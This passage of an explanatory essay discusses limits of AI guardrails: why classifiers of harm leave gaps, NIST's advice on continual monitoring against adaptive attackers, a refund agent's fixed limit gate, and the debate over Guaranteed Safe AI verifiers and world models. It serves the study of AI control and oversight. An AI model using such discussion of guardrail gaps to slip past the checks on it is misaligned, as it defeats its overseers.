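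This becomes a theorem if we assume that harm is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly classify every outcome as harmful or harmless. Every gate that always answers must then allow something harmful or deny something harmless. Nobody has proved the assumption for a shop's refunds, and it may be false. Even if it is false, the rules will have gaps in practice because the owners can't list in advance everything they would object to.

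Both kinds of guardrail have this weakness, but it is worse in those that judge language. A gate applies its existing rules correctly, whereas a classifier often has no exact rule to apply. Vassilev's example is the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A chatbot that refused every ambiguous request would be little use. Tether's developers likewise set aside sessions that no formal monitor could judge without understanding their content.

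NIST recommends replacing "one and done" security with constant monitoring and updating. Testers should look for new attacks before real attackers find them, developers should update the guardrails against each one, and operators should limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice even without the theorem, and the experiments with adaptive attackers support it better than the theorem does.

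For the refund agent, the advice applies mainly to what the gate doesn't check. The shop doesn't have to keep patching the per-order limit, because no prompt can change how the gate adds. The shop could cap the agent's total daily refunds to limit the damage from unforeseen harms.

### Can proofs reach the physical world?

Some researchers want proofs about machines and living things, not just about database records such as refunds. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue for hardware that provably works only under set conditions. For example, a machine that makes DNA might be built to make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved body.

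David Dalrymple and colleagues have a broader proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises it, a verifier would check a powerful AI system's outputs against a safety specification before they could affect the world. The verifier would use a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings would respond.

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model. In passages quoted in the response, he argues that the guarantees would cover only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the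 one described in the proof. As for DNA, he thinks predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating entire human bodies.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a machine that checks signatures, which doesn't have to predict what a sequence does to a body because people have already judged that. Like the refund gate, it has a simple rule and relies on a list of trusted things: the approving organization, its secret key and the hardware. Dickson's question about whether the machine matches the proof still applies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but concedes that this also requires trusting that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

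For the broader proposal, the response argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is right. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still support a guarantee. The response also denies that Guaranteed Safe AI promises 100% safety, because the guarantee may be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. While the system runs, a monitor would compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a more cautious controller if they diverged.

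The response applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it in. This is also conservative refusal, and the response accepts that the check would reject some useful gene therapies.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, thinks biology is far from ready for such proofs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the function of much human RNA is unknown and estimates that the proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The protein check requires less than a full simulation, but someone would still have to establish that it never misses a way into a cell. The check also covers only one kind of harm, since a virus that can't infect people might destroy crops.

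The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The response describes chatbots as a poor fit for Guaranteed Safe AI, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids. They disagree about whether a world model can be conservative enough to be correct and still allow useful actions. A proof can't settle that, because it assumes the model is correct. Engineers will have to test this by experiment for each application.
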